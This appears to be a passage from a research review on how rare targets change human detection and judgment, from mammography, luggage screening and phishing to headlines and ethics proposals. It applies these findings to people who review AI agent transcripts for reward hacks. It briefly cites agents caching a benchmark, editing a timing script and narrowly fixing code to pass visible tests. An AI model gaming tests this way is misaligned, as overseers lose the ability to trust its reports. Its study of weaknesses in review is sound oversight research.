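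A small rise in the criterion (c) would explain most of this. After an overnight break, English readers wrongly recalled 4.7% of healthy women among their first 30 cases and 3.5% among cases 91 to 200. If d′ stayed the same, c would have to rise by 0.14 to produce this drop, which would lower a reader's detection rate from 80% of cancers to 76%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the real loss may be smaller, because English readers already recall women with very slight signs, and a stricter reader would mainly stop recalling those women. A rise of 0.14 is about a third of the difference in c between clinic and laboratory in the study by Evans and colleagues.

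English readers each examine at least 5,000 cases a year, so learning the prevalence can't easily explain why they became stricter within a session. Their recall rate was also higher when they resumed after a break, and higher still after a night away. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues use the two-threshold model of rare-target search to propose that, as a session goes on, readers demand more evidence and lower their quitting threshold. This is consistent with the faster reading, but so is warming up.

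Faster reading might reduce accuracy more for transcripts than for mammograms. Within a quarter of a second, an expert can tell something about whether a mammogram is abnormal, and this first impression guides the rest of the search. A reviewer can't take in a ten-minute transcript that quickly. If reviewers spent a quarter less time on each transcript, as the mammogram readers did on each case by their 200th, they might do it by not opening the benchmark script.

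Evidence from slower reading is thinner. In *Take a break* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2023), 45 breast screeners read 40 three-dimensional scans in an average of 106 minutes, or about two and a half minutes per scan. Readers without a break reported more fatigue than those with one (44% against 33%). The full paper, which has the same title, found no significant effect of breaks on accuracy. But these readers knew they were in a study, and the set contained far more cancers than a normal workload, so they may have been unusually attentive.

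### Working under pressure

Airport security officers have less freedom than mammogram readers to pause over a difficult case, and their results suggest when time on task starts to matter. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), 22 officers at an international airport inspected luggage for up to 60 minutes at a time over four months. They had at most 20 seconds per image, and the system inserted pictures of fictional threats to measure detection. Their hit rate stayed stable over the hour at low and average workloads, but fell at high workloads as officers traded accuracy for speed.

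An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern. When trained officers doing their normal job inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so their miss rate more than doubled. At slower rates, the hit rate did not drop. A reviewer with a daily quota of transcripts may be closer to the officers working at the faster rate than to someone who can take as long as each transcript needs.

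The officers could also stop early if they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average. The stable hit rates therefore come from people who had some control over when to stop, as mammogram readers do, and are weaker evidence about a reviewer who has to keep going.

### Separating rarity from fatigue

The rarity of targets can change people's decisions even when their performance does not decline over an hour of work. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger had professional officers inspect simulated luggage for an hour, with or without breaks, and varied how often the bags contained a threat. Performance did not decline in either group, and breaks reduced distress but did not affect performance. The officers' criterion for reporting a threat shifted with how often threats appeared.

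This work suggests that a transcript reviewer who controls the pace and can stop when tired would do only slightly worse over the first hour or two. They would probably read faster and flag somewhat less as the session went on. A reviewer under a quota could do considerably worse. These estimates come from people looking at pictures, and following an argument through code for two hours may be more tiring. If a single transcript takes hours to read, the reader may also have forgotten an early step by the time a later one makes it suspicious.

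The argument that rarity matters applies to self-paced work better than the argument that time on task matters. Expecting the next item to be clean can raise a reviewer's criterion for reporting a hack, whether the evidence appears briefly or stays on the page. Rereading helps only a reviewer who suspects there is something to find. Shorter shifts might help a tired reviewer, but they would probably do little about misses caused by rarity, because hacks would be just as rare.

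## Phishing emails and false headlines: rare deception in text

A phishing email poses as a message from a trusted sender to steal passwords, money or personal data. It looks like ordinary mail, and people can recognize it mostly by what it says and where its links lead. False news headlines also look much like true ones. Psychologists have varied how rare both kinds of deception are, so their experiments can show whether rarity makes people miss targets they have to read and understand. Most of the results suggest that it does, but results are less consistent across the phishing studies than across the image studies.

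### Rare attacks in an inbox

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people a simulated clerical job that involved 300 emails with sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. Attacks succeeded significantly more often at 1%, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of prevalence, as detection did in the Airport Scanner game. On such a curve, accuracy should drop nearly as much from 20% to 5% as from 5% to 1%. However, many curves can pass near three points, and a logarithmic one must fail at very low prevalence, where it would predict negative accuracy.

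At the 1% attack rate, each person received only three attacks, compared with 15 at 5% and 60 at 20%. A person's detection rate at 1% could therefore only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Twenty people at 1% would receive as many attacks in total as one person at 20%, so the estimate for the rarest attacks is by far the least precise.

These three attacks also came late. If attacks arrive in random order, the first is on average about the 75th email at 1% and the 5th email at 20%. By then, people in the 1% condition have had a lot of practice treating emails as routine without any practice spotting an attack. Everyone handled 300 emails, so the length of the job can't explain why the rare attacks succeeded more often. But differences in practice with attacks could explain part of it, which would be a separate effect from expecting few attacks.

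Sawyer and Hancock call their result a "prevalence paradox": as an automatic filter improves, attacks become rarer, and the person behind the filter becomes more likely to miss each one that gets through. But a better filter will usually still help overall. If it cuts attacks from 5% of emails to 1%, more attacks can succeed only if the miss rate rises more than five-fold, which is impossible if people already missed a fifth of them. The same applies to an automated monitor that removes most reward hacks before a person reads the transcripts. That person might miss a larger share of the remaining hacks, but there would be far fewer to miss. The remaining hacks would also be the ones the monitor failed to detect, so they might be harder for people to spot too, regardless of how rare they were.

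Attacks may be rarer still in a real inbox, especially behind a good filter. If one email in 400 were an attack, for example, nearly half of people who read 300 emails would see none. An experimenter measuring misses at such a low prevalence would need very many people or very many emails per person.

### When sensitivity falls too

In images, rarity mainly raises the criterion and leaves sensitivity about the same. But in Sarno and Neider's *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (2021), low phishing prevalence reduced people's sensitivity (d′) when they classified emails as legitimate or not. According to a summary in *Within-Email Visual Emphasis and Phishing Detection Accuracy*, a student-journal paper, 54 people in this experiment judged 100 emails, of which 5, 25 or 50 were phishing. That would be 18 people at each prevalence if Sarno and Neider divided them evenly.

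Higher stakes or a reminder to be suspicious can correct a strict criterion, but they can't by themselves restore lost sensitivity. A reader with a d′ of 1 and a criterion (c) of 0 catches 69% of phishing emails and wrongly flags 31% of honest ones. If d′ falls to 0.5, the reader can still catch 69%, but only by flagging half of the honest emails.

One possible reason rarity reduces sensitivity for emails, when it doesn't clearly do so for images, is that people check less when phishing is rare. The evidence in an email is often in places people have to check deliberately, such as the sender's full address or a link's destination. The same student paper cites eye-tracking studies in which people's attention to such details was inconsistent and often limited. Someone who expects honest mail may read the message and skip the address. With less evidence, they become worse at telling phishing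 from honest mail, whatever their criterion. A transcript reviewer who never opens the benchmark script likewise has less evidence to judge by.

Practice is another possible cause. People with 50 phishing emails in their set had more examples to learn from than people with five. Even without being told the right answers, they might have noticed that several emails used the same trick.

Part of the apparent loss could also come from how d′ is calculated. The usual formula assumes that the evidence is equally spread out for phishing and honest emails. Suppose instead that its standard deviation is 1 for honest emails and 0.8 for phishing emails, and that the phishing average is one unit higher. If a reader raises their threshold for flagging from 0.5 to 1.5 units above the honest average, the formula gives a fall in d′ from 1.1 to 0.9, although the reader's ability hasn't changed. Unequal spread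 can therefore produce a small drop, but probably not a large one.

Phishing detection was near chance in all three of Sarno and Neider's experiments. People were still overconfident, rated the task as fairly easy and saw little threat in the emails. A reader who thinks the job is going well has no reason to start checking addresses. But people who are close to guessing may not know what to check for, and a trained engineer reading a transcript usually has a better idea.

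The other two experiments varied the number of emails. In one, 75 people had an hour to get through 100, 200 or 300 emails, which gave them between 36 and 12 seconds per email. The larger load made the task seem harder. In the third experiment, with 72 people, high load reduced accuracy when half of the emails were phishing. A heavy workload can therefore reduce accuracy even when targets are common, so a study of transcript review would have to keep the workload the same at each prevalence.

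A later master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (Wei, 2023), failed to reproduce the prevalence effect. It used real emails, and more of them, and randomly assigned people to a prevalence of 1%, 3%, 5% or 20%. Sensitivity, criterion and miss rate did not differ significantly between the groups. This is weak evidence that there is no effect, because a moderate one could easily go undetected with so few phishing emails at the lower prevalences. But failed replications often stay in theses while positive results reach journals, which should somewhat lower confidence in the published effects. People probably miss a larger share of phishing emails when such emails are rare, but how much larger is very uncertain.

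### Training sets and warnings

The emails people have recently seen can also affect how they treat later ones. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) trained people on sets in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the emails were phishing. Participants took a test before training and another afterwards, each with 20% phishing, and the second test used new emails. People who had trained with more phishing caught more of it afterwards, but they also wrongly flagged more legitimate emails. A lower criterion would have this effect, and the result matches the vigilance experiments in which people trained with frequent targets later detected more targets.

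Training for transcript review could easily do the same, since an instructor would naturally choose mostly transcripts that contain hacks. New reviewers would catch more hacks at first and raise more false alarms. Their extra suspicion might fade after a few weeks of mostly clean transcripts, and a test straight after training would not reveal this. Evaluations of such training should therefore report false alarms along with hits. Otherwise, readers could mistake a greater readiness to flag transcripts for skill.

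Telling people the base rate appears to have less effect. In *Quantifying phishing susceptibility for detection and behavior decisions*, Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016) told some participants how common phishing was, which made no apparent difference to their performance. This comparison did not test the effect of prevalence itself.

Canfield and colleagues also asked people to judge whether an email was phishing or to decide what to do with it, and performance differed between the two tasks. People who expected worse consequences from their actions were less willing to treat emails as legitimate, as the formula for the best criterion implies they should be. Despite this caution, their limited ability to detect phishing left them vulnerable. A transcript reviewer may likewise have to judge privately whether a transcript contains a hack and decide whether to file a report that delays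 a colleague's release. An experiment that only asks for the private judgment might therefore underestimate how many hacks reviewers miss at work.

### Headlines in mostly true feeds

The headline experiments show more clearly how rarity might affect a judgment about meaning. In *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Orchinik, Martel and colleagues showed people news feeds with either mostly true or mostly false headlines. People made more errors, and made them faster, on whichever kind was less common in their feed, and fewer errors on the more common kind. The first experiment was a large preregistered survey. The second repeated it with incentives, so the errors were probably not due only to a lack of effort.

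People believed more of the false headlines when the feed was mostly true and rejected more of the true ones when it was mostly false, so general laziness or trustfulness can't explain both errors.

Misinformation researchers often label these errors the other way round. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, for example, treats true information as the signal, so believing something false counts as a false alarm. If the false headline is the target, the same error is a miss. Under either labelling, the feeds increased one kind of error and reduced the other, which is the usual pattern in visual search.

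People may also judge more accurately when targets are common. In an online experiment with 499 people, Lee et al. presented true and false claims about health and science either in a balanced mix or with the false claims in a row. After a run of false claims, people were more likely to call later ones false, and their judgments became more accurate. They might have learned to recognise false claims, as people in the phishing experiments could have done. But answering "false" more readily also improves accuracy by itself if enough of the later claims are false.

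In an MIT thesis on the same headline experiment, *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, Orchinik (2024) reports that the expectations people formed in one feed spilled over into new environments. Orchinik also notes that most of the news Americans consume is true, so a quick inclination to believe it usually serves them well. A reviewer who has spent months with honest agents could be similarly inclined to trust a new model that cheats far more often.

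People can pick up such expectations without trying to judge accuracy. In *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* (Orchinik, Rand and Bhui, 2024), 4,966 people first saw 16 headlines and indicated only whether they would like, comment on or share each one. Twelve of the headlines were true in one group and four in the other. Participants then rated how much they believed 18 headlines, some of which they had already seen. Repetition raised belief by about two points on a 100-point scale overall, but by less among people whose feed had been mostly false. Repetition might similarly make a reviewer more likely to believe an agent that reports again and again that all tests pass, especially if the reviewer has learned to trust that agent.

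### How experience sets the starting point

*Adaptive Intuitions* explains the headline errors with a drift-diffusion model of how people deliberate. Such models treat a quick choice between two answers as the gradual collection of noisy evidence (*Quantifying the impact of persuasiveness, cautiousness and prior beliefs in (mis)information sharing*, 2024). A person's judgment is like a marker on a line with "true" at one end and "false" at the other. As the person reads and thinks, evidence pushes the marker towards one end at an average speed called the drift rate, while random noise jolts it back and forth. The person gives whichever answer the marker reaches first. People answer clear items quickly and accurately because the drift rate is high, but they are slower and less accurate on difficult items, where it is close to zero.

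After a person has seen many true headlines, the marker starts closer to "true". When a false headline appears, the marker has to cross most of the line for the person to answer correctly, but a little noise toward "true" is enough for a wrong answer. This explains why people make more errors on the rarer kind of headline, and make them faster.

The starting point works like a prior probability, meaning how likely the person thinks a headline is to be true before considering it. Suppose that a person starts with odds of r to 1 that the headline is true, weighs the evidence correctly, and answers once the odds reach K to 1 in either direction. The error rates are then:

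false headlines believed = (r − 1/K) / (K − 1/K)

true headlines rejected = (1/r − 1/K) / (K − 1/K)

The table compares a feed in which half of the headlines are true (r = 1) with one in which three quarters are (r = 3). These are illustrations, not results from the experiments.

| Certainty required before answering | True headlines in the feed | False headlines believed | True headlines rejected |
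|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (K = 9) | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% (K = 9) | 75% | 32.5% | 2.5% |
| 99% (K = 99) | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 99% (K = 99) | 75% | 3% | 0.3% |

In the first two rows, the person misjudges 10% of headlines, but in the mostly true feed most of the errors are misses. If false headlines are the targets, c rises from 0 to 0.75, while d′ falls only from 2.6 to 2.4. A change in the starting point can therefore look like the criterion shift in visual search, even though the person requires the same certainty as before.

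In this model, longer deliberation can undo most of the starting bias. Someone who holds out for 99% certainty believes only 3% of the false headlines in the mostly true feed, but needs about three times as long on average to judge one. They are still three times as likely to miss a false headline as they would be in a balanced feed, but the difference shrinks from 22.5 percentage points to two. Real deliberation seems to help in a similar way. *Fake news, fast and slow*, a 2020 study listed in *Papers related to misinformation from David Rand and Gordon Pennycook's research team*, found that deliberation reduced belief in false headlines but not in true ones, according to its subtitle. This is what one would expect if people start out leaning towards "true" and the evidence then corrects them.

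However, deliberation helps only if it brings in more evidence. If a headline gives readers nothing to go on, further thought only adds noise, which weakens the effect of their starting bias and moves their answers toward chance. Deliberation would also help less if experience changed how people interpret the evidence rather than where they start, because they would keep misreading it however long they thought. *Adaptive Intuitions* attributes the errors to the starting point, but this is an inference from modelling people's answers, and habit could produce similar ones. Someone who has answered "true" ten times in a row may do so again before taking in the headline, much as observers did with the "absent" key in some visual searches. Letting people correct their answers would help to distinguish habit from a biased starting point.

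A short reminder about accuracy may make people more careful about what they share. Butler, Prike and Ecker (2024), in *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence*, ran a simulated social-media feed with 1,387 people, in which false headlines made up 50%, 20% or 12.5% of the posts. Some people first read a message about the importance of accuracy and rated the accuracy of one false headline. These steps widened the gap between how often they shared true and false headlines when false ones were less common. The study measured sharing, not detection, and people sometimes share things they don't believe. Its design is still useful for studying prevalence, because Butler and colleagues based their main analyses on the same ten false headlines in every condition. The rare targets were therefore no harder than the common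 ones, which is not certain for the banned items in Airport Scanner.

A reviewer who knows that 1% of transcripts contain hacks can be 99% sure that a transcript is clean before opening it. Under the model, if 99% certainty is enough for them, they should pass every transcript unread. To catch nine hacks in ten, they would have to keep reading each transcript until they were about 99.9% sure it was clean. Few people can tell these two levels of confidence apart, so a reviewer who feels "almost certain" may have learned very little from the transcript.

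### How close this comes to a reward hack

Phishing emails and the cached benchmark are both disguised as normal work, and no particular shape or colour gives them away. But an email is short, and one detail is often decisive once the reader looks at it, as with the agent that edited the timing script. False headlines differ because the whole item is in view and the reader has to judge from background knowledge whether it is plausible. Recognising the cached benchmark requires finding the detail in the benchmark script and then judging from background knowledge what it means for real users.

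Rarity could interfere with both steps in the same transcript. Suppose a reviewer opens the script 80% of the time and recognises the hack in 80% of the scripts they open. They miss 36% of such hacks. If rarity lowers both figures to 60%, they miss 64%. The two effects could also reinforce each other. A reviewer who already leans towards "clean" has less reason to open the script, and may then never see the evidence that would correct them.

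Transcript length complicates the comparison. A longer transcript gives the reviewer more time and evidence, which should help them overcome an initial bias. But in the headline model, the evidence points on average towards the right answer from the beginning, whereas most of a hacked transcript may be honest, competent work. If 195 of an agent's 200 commands are sensible and the reviewer counts each one as a sign that the transcript is clean, they grow more confident of that until they reach the five that matter. A reviewer who stops when they feel sure could therefore stop too early, even after a long read. Drift-diffusion models also describe simple, rapid decisions, so nobody should expect one to predict in detail how an engineer reads code for ten minutes.

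In other ways, transcripts may be easier to judge. Phishers write to deceive the reader, but an agent that games a benchmark isn't necessarily trying to fool anyone who reads its transcript. The agent that edited the timing script openly explained why. An engineer reviewing code should also have more relevant expertise than the people in the phishing experiments, whose accuracy was close to chance. These differences could greatly reduce the total number of misses without removing the effect of rarity, much as expertise did in the image studies.

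Headlines and emails also have settled labels in these experiments, whereas people can disagree about whether something is a reward hack. The other items a person sees may therefore change what they consider suspicious. A preprint by Levari and colleagues, listed on MIT's *Publications* page, is titled *Blatantly false news increases belief in news that is merely implausible*. If blatant hacks similarly make a questionable cache seem acceptable by comparison, removing them could make reviewers more suspicious of the cache, even though hacks overall had become rarer.

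## Unethical research proposals: when rarity makes people flag more

When targets become rare, people sometimes flag more items instead of fewer. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect for coloured dots, faces and written proposals for scientific studies. The proposals are the most like reward hacks, because people judge them by their meaning and can disagree about where to draw the line. If transcript reviewers behaved like the people who judged the proposals, rarer hacks would lead to more false alarms and perhaps fewer misses.

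### From blue dots to ethics reviews

In the first of seven experiments, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, each for half a second, and decided whether each one was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. Half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout for one group, while for the other that share fell in steps from 50% to 6%. By the end, the second group called some dots blue that they had earlier called "not blue", while the first group's answers hardly changed. When blue dots became more common in a later experiment, people became less willing to call a dot blue. Another 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and began to see neutral faces as threats when threatening ones became rare.

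For the last experiment, Levari and colleagues wrote short research proposals, averaging about 25 words. About 360 people online rated whether each study should go ahead, and the researchers used the ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. An ethical proposal asked participants to list cities they would like to visit. An ambiguous one gave participants a plant that causes itching and told them it was a remedy for itching. An unethical one asked participants to lick frozen human faeces.

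Eighty-four students then acted as an ethics board. Each approved or rejected 240 proposals, with no time limit and no feedback on whether they were right. One group saw equal numbers of each kind of proposal throughout. For the other group, a third of the first 96 proposals were unethical, and that share then fell in steps to about 4% for the last 72. This second group rejected ambiguous proposals more often in the last 48 decisions than in the first 48, and the first group did not. The interaction between group, time and ethical rating was clearly different from zero (b = 5.10, 95% confidence interval 3.09 to 7.10), although this coefficient can't be read directly as a number of extra rejections.

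The experiment gives much less information about clear targets, because at 4% each student saw only about two clearly unethical proposals in the last 48, which makes roughly 80 judgments across the whole group. It had little chance of detecting whether students approved a few more of these while rejecting more of the ambiguous ones. Whether a proposal is acceptable has no objectively correct answer, so Levari and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity (d′) or the criterion (c), and the extra rejections were not necessarily mistakes. They were inconsistent, though, since the students had approved very similar proposals an hour earlier.

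Other studies have found the same pattern in text, though it was not always strong. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) used the same design with 138 students, who judged whether statements about a person's behaviour described a mental illness. As clear cases became rare, students called more statements signs of illness, including some of the clear ones. The effect was small (p = .02), and the study had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (Devine, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) repeated the proposals experiment with 60 younger and 60 older adults, and the older group's judgments shifted less.

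A related finding about body size failed to replicate. The original study reported that young women called more bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that reruns psychology experiments, repeated the study with 201 participants and found a much smaller change that was not statistically significant. Its report attributes this result to the design both studies used, in which participants rarely saw the bodies they were most likely to disagree about. This left little room to detect a change in which bodies they called overweight. The explanation is plausible, so the failed replication is only weak evidence against the effect.

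### Warnings and payments

Levari and colleagues tried to prevent the shift with the dots, but not with the proposals. In one experiment, they told people in advance that blue dots would become less common, and the shift still occurred. In another, they asked some people to give the same answer whenever they saw the same dot again, and offered some of these people $10 if they were among the five most consistent participants. Every group with falling prevalence still shifted. The interaction that measures the shift was 22.0 without any instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus. The bonus may have helped somewhat, but it was small and didn't remove the effect.

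These failures may not carry over to written cases. The exact shade at which purple becomes blue is hard to put into words, so people asked to be consistent had to rely on memory. A review team could adopt a written rule, such as counting code as a hack if it works only for the inputs in the test file. The rule wouldn't settle every case, but reviewers could check each new case against it rather than rely on a vague memory of previous ones.

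### Why the boundary moves

A common explanation is that people judge each item partly by comparing it with the others they have seen. In range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, a judgment depends on both where an item falls between the most extreme items and how it ranks among all of them.

This could affect transcript review. Suppose that a third of transcripts are clean, a third are borderline and a third contain blatant hacks. A case in the middle of the borderline group is halfway between the extremes in severity and ranks above half of the transcripts. If position and rank count equally, its suspicion score is 0.5. If blatant hacks fall to 4% and the other two groups share the rest equally, the same case ranks above 72% of transcripts and its score rises to 0.61. A reviewer who flags anything above 0.6 would have passed the case before but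 would flag it now.

Albrecht and Spektor (2025) report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that Levari tested this explanation in 2022 by making the remaining examples of the rare category more extreme, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, and that this reduced or eliminated the shift. In the transcript example, if the few remaining hacks were so blatant that the borderline case lay only 30% of the way up the range, its score would be 0.51 and the reviewer would pass it. Occasional blatant hacks might therefore keep reviewers from becoming too strict about minor ones, and reviewers might become stricter if an automated filter removed all the blatant hacks.

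The comparison may affect more than the labels people use. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports that people also rated the similarity between colours differently when 90% of the colours came from one category, even though nobody had to name a category.

People also tend to repeat their own recent answers, which works against the shift. Devine and colleagues used a model by Robert Wilson that includes both tendencies:

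log-odds of flagging = general bias + current item + recent items + own recent answers

In this model, people judge each proposal in contrast to recent ones, so an ambiguous proposal seems worse after a run of harmless ones. They also tend to repeat their recent answers, so someone who has just approved ten proposals is more likely to approve the next. Older adults repeated their answers more, which may partly explain why their judgments shifted less. Both effects would influence a transcript reviewer who has passed every transcript for a week, and the model alone doesn't establish which would be stronger.

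### Feedback can reverse the direction

The students in the ethics experiment demanded less before rejecting a proposal, which looks like the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed that the same people can shift in either direction when judging the same dots. Their 51 participants judged 600 dots while being told after each answer whether it was right, and 600 without this feedback. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue when they had feedback and more when they didn't. Sensitivity stayed about the same, so the change was mainly in the criterion.

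Lyu and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to different information in the two conditions. The reviewer from earlier, who flags 84% of targets and 16% of clean items, makes as many misses as false alarms at 50% prevalence, but nine false alarms for every miss at 10%. Feedback makes this imbalance obvious, and the natural response is to flag less. If both errors are equally bad, flagging less is also the right response, since the formula for the best criterion gives a c of 1.1 at 10% prevalence instead of 0.

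Without feedback, the reviewer can't count their errors but can notice how often they flag. At 50% prevalence, they flag half the items. At 10%, they would flag only 23%, and they might conclude that they had become too lenient. To return to flagging half, they would have to lower c to about −0.9, which would cut misses from 16% to 3% but raise false alarms from 16% to 45%. People in the experiments shifted in the same direction, but much less.

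A computer simulation fits this account of feedback. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network to sort items into two categories, giving it the correct labels as it learned. When 16% of the test items came from the rarer category, the network missed 39% of those and made almost no false alarms. They present this as evidence that simple learning can't produce the shift that Levari and colleagues found. But the network learned from correct labels, so it is more like the people who received feedback.

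Feedback in one part of a session can also affect the next part. In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues used shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, with rounded shapes as the targets. People who started without feedback became more willing to report targets as they became rarer, but people who had just finished the feedback condition did not. This second group seemed to have kept the strict criterion they had learned with feedback, and sometimes failed to report even the clearest targets.

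### Where removing feedback reverses the effect, and where it only weakens it

The reversal is less reliable with more realistic material. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 people used a phone app to judge whether photographs of skin lesions showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Melanomas made up either 50% or 20% of a set of 80 images. With feedback, people were less willing to call a lesion melanoma at the lower prevalence. Without feedback, c fell slightly, from 0.34 at 50% prevalence to 0.31 at 20%. That change is in the opposite direction but could easily be due to chance.

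*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) compared 25 novices with 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, as they looked for abnormal white blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became less willing to call a cell abnormal if they received feedback, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed reliably. Among people who did the part without feedback first, the criterion c went from 0.04 to −0.09 for novices, who had received feedback during training, and from 0.37 to 0.31 for professionals, who had no training in the study. These groups had only 13 and 9 people, so a modest shift in either direction could have gone undetected.

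The professionals were already strict at 50% prevalence, before they received any feedback in the experiment. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that the professionals brought this habit from jobs in which abnormal cells are rare. Rarity could therefore have affected them years earlier, even though they showed no further shift in the experiment.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tested visual search itself. People looked for a T among Ls, and the T appeared on 80% or 20% of trials. In a group of 106 people who received feedback, lower prevalence led to more misses and shorter searches on trials without a T. In a group of 98 people who received no feedback, lower prevalence increased false alarms but did not reliably change misses or search times. A looser criterion would explain the extra false alarms, but it should also have reduced misses.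 Perhaps most misses happened because people never looked at the T, in which case being more willing to say "yes" would not have helped.

The meta-analysis of visual search by Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift towards strictness in studies with trial-level feedback than in studies without it (b = −0.97, 95% confidence interval −1.86 to −0.08, p = .034). This was the main hypothesis, but the evidence for it is modest because it was one of only two significant results in 24 regressions, and studies with and without feedback may differ in other ways.

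The coefficient also suggests that people in visual search become stricter even without feedback. The average shift across all the studies was −1.80. If feedback accounts for about −0.97 of the shift where it is present, the average without feedback should still be large, between −1.80 and −0.83 depending on how many of the studies used feedback.

The table combines these results with others that Caruso and colleagues and the two papers by Lyu review.

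| What people judged | Rare targets, with feedback | Rare targets, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | Stricter | Looser |
| Bumpy and rounded shapes | Stricter | Looser, unless feedback came first |
| Research proposals | Not tested | Looser |
| Whether two photos show the same person | Stricter | Looser in some studies, unchanged in another |
| Letters (T among Ls) | More misses | More false alarms, misses unchanged |
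| Skin lesions | Stricter | No reliable change |
| Blood cells | Stricter | No reliable change |
| Fingerprints, judged by examiners | Stricter | No change |
| Road hazards | Stricter | No reliable change |
| Visual search, average of many studies | Much stricter | Probably stricter, but less so |

The clearest reversals come from categories whose boundaries people largely set for themselves, such as "blue" or "unethical". Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe similarly note that the reversal is weaker and less consistent for materials with a clear standard of correctness. But no study has systematically varied how clear the standard is, so this pattern comes from comparing quite different experiments. Cox's letters also don't fit the pattern well, because everyone agrees on what a T is.

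### What transcript reviewers learn about their mistakes

Transcript reviewers rarely find out whether their judgments were right, and "reward hack" has no precise definition. In both respects, their task is more like the ethics experiment than like most visual search experiments. Reviewers might therefore flag more borderline cases as hacks become rare, though there are two reasons to doubt this.

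First, reviewers often know that hacks are rare. Radiologists and other medical experts miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without feedback, as in the breast-screening study by Evans and colleagues. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe attribute this to the experts knowing how rare disease is. They also describe an earlier experiment with blood cells in which telling people the prevalence made them stricter about what they flagged when it was low. Participants in the phishing study by Canfield and colleagues didn't respond noticeably to such information, so the effect isn't guaranteed. Still, a reviewer who believes that one transcript in a hundred contains a hack has no reason to take a long run of clean transcripts as a sign that they are being too lenient.

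Expertise could also make this bias harder to correct. In the same blood-cell experiment, knowing the prevalence mostly changed which answer novices initially leaned towards, but in experts it had more effect on how they evaluated the image. As with the headlines, further thought helps less when people misread the evidence. An experienced engineer who expects honest work may see a cache as good engineering no matter how long they look at it.

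Second, the feedback reviewers get is probably one-sided, because engineers object to false alarms while misses often go undiscovered. At 1% prevalence, about 19 of every 20 flags from a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 are false alarms. If reviewers hear about those false alarms but never about the hacks they missed, they have a strong reason to flag less, even if the organisation cares far more about misses.

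Experiments with misleading feedback support the idea that people respond to the errors they think they are making. Caruso and colleagues describe a study in which Schwark and colleagues falsely told searchers that they had missed targets. The searchers then found more real targets but also raised more false alarms. In another study, Kunar and colleagues gave people reading mammograms exaggerated summaries of their misses, and the readers became too ready to report cancer. A reviewer who hears only about false alarms gets the opposite feedback, though nobody seems to have tested how this affects transcript review.

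There is less evidence on delayed feedback. Caruso and colleagues found no effect of summaries given after each block of trials, but all six estimates came from a single publication. The researchers suggest that immediate feedback may work through a kind of learning that delays disrupt. If so, a quarterly report on missed hacks might do little to change the habits of a reviewer, even one who reads it carefully.

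Feedback during training could have longer-lasting effects. In Wolfe's skin-lesion study, people were more willing to report melanoma after a set with feedback in which melanomas were common, and less willing after one in which they were rare. Sets without feedback had no clear effect on the next set. The effect of sets with feedback was as large in the second half of the next set as in the first, and it did not fade measurably when people waited longer between sets, in some cases until another day. So if the instructor gives feedback on each training example, the prevalence of hacks in those examples may affect how readily people flag hacks for at least a few days.

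### Clear hacks and borderline fixes

The accounts make different predictions for clear and borderline cases. The cached benchmark from the beginning of this reference is a fairly clear case once a reviewer knows that the timing script repeats one input and that real users don't. A borderline case is an agent that has to fix a date parser and adds support for only the two date formats in the visible tests that used to crash it. Some engineers would call this gaming the tests, and others would call it a sensible minimal fix.

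| What influences the reviewer when hacks are rare | Cached benchmark | Narrow fix to the date parser |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hacks are rare | More misses | Fewer flags |
| Hearing about false alarms but not misses | More misses | Fewer flags |
| Trying to keep up their usual rate of flagging | Fewer misses, if they read the script | More flags |
| Comparing each case with recent ones | Little change | More flags |
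| Stopping early | More misses | Little change, if the fix is easy to see |

The low-prevalence effect and the widening of the category could both occur in the same reviewer. A reviewer who rarely finds anything in benchmark scripts might stop opening them, and so miss more caches. The same reviewer might become stricter about narrow fixes, which are visible in the final code without any searching.

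The ethics experiment is only a limited guide to how much transcript reviewers would widen their definition of a hack. Its participants were students who read a sentence or two, had all the relevant information, and faced no consequences for rejecting a harmless study. The unethical share also fell from a third to 4% within a single session. A reviewer who has seen hacks in 1% of transcripts since their first day has no recent period of frequent hacks to compare with, so they may have no usual flagging rate to return to. The prediction applies better to a team whose new model suddenly hacks much less often than the old one.

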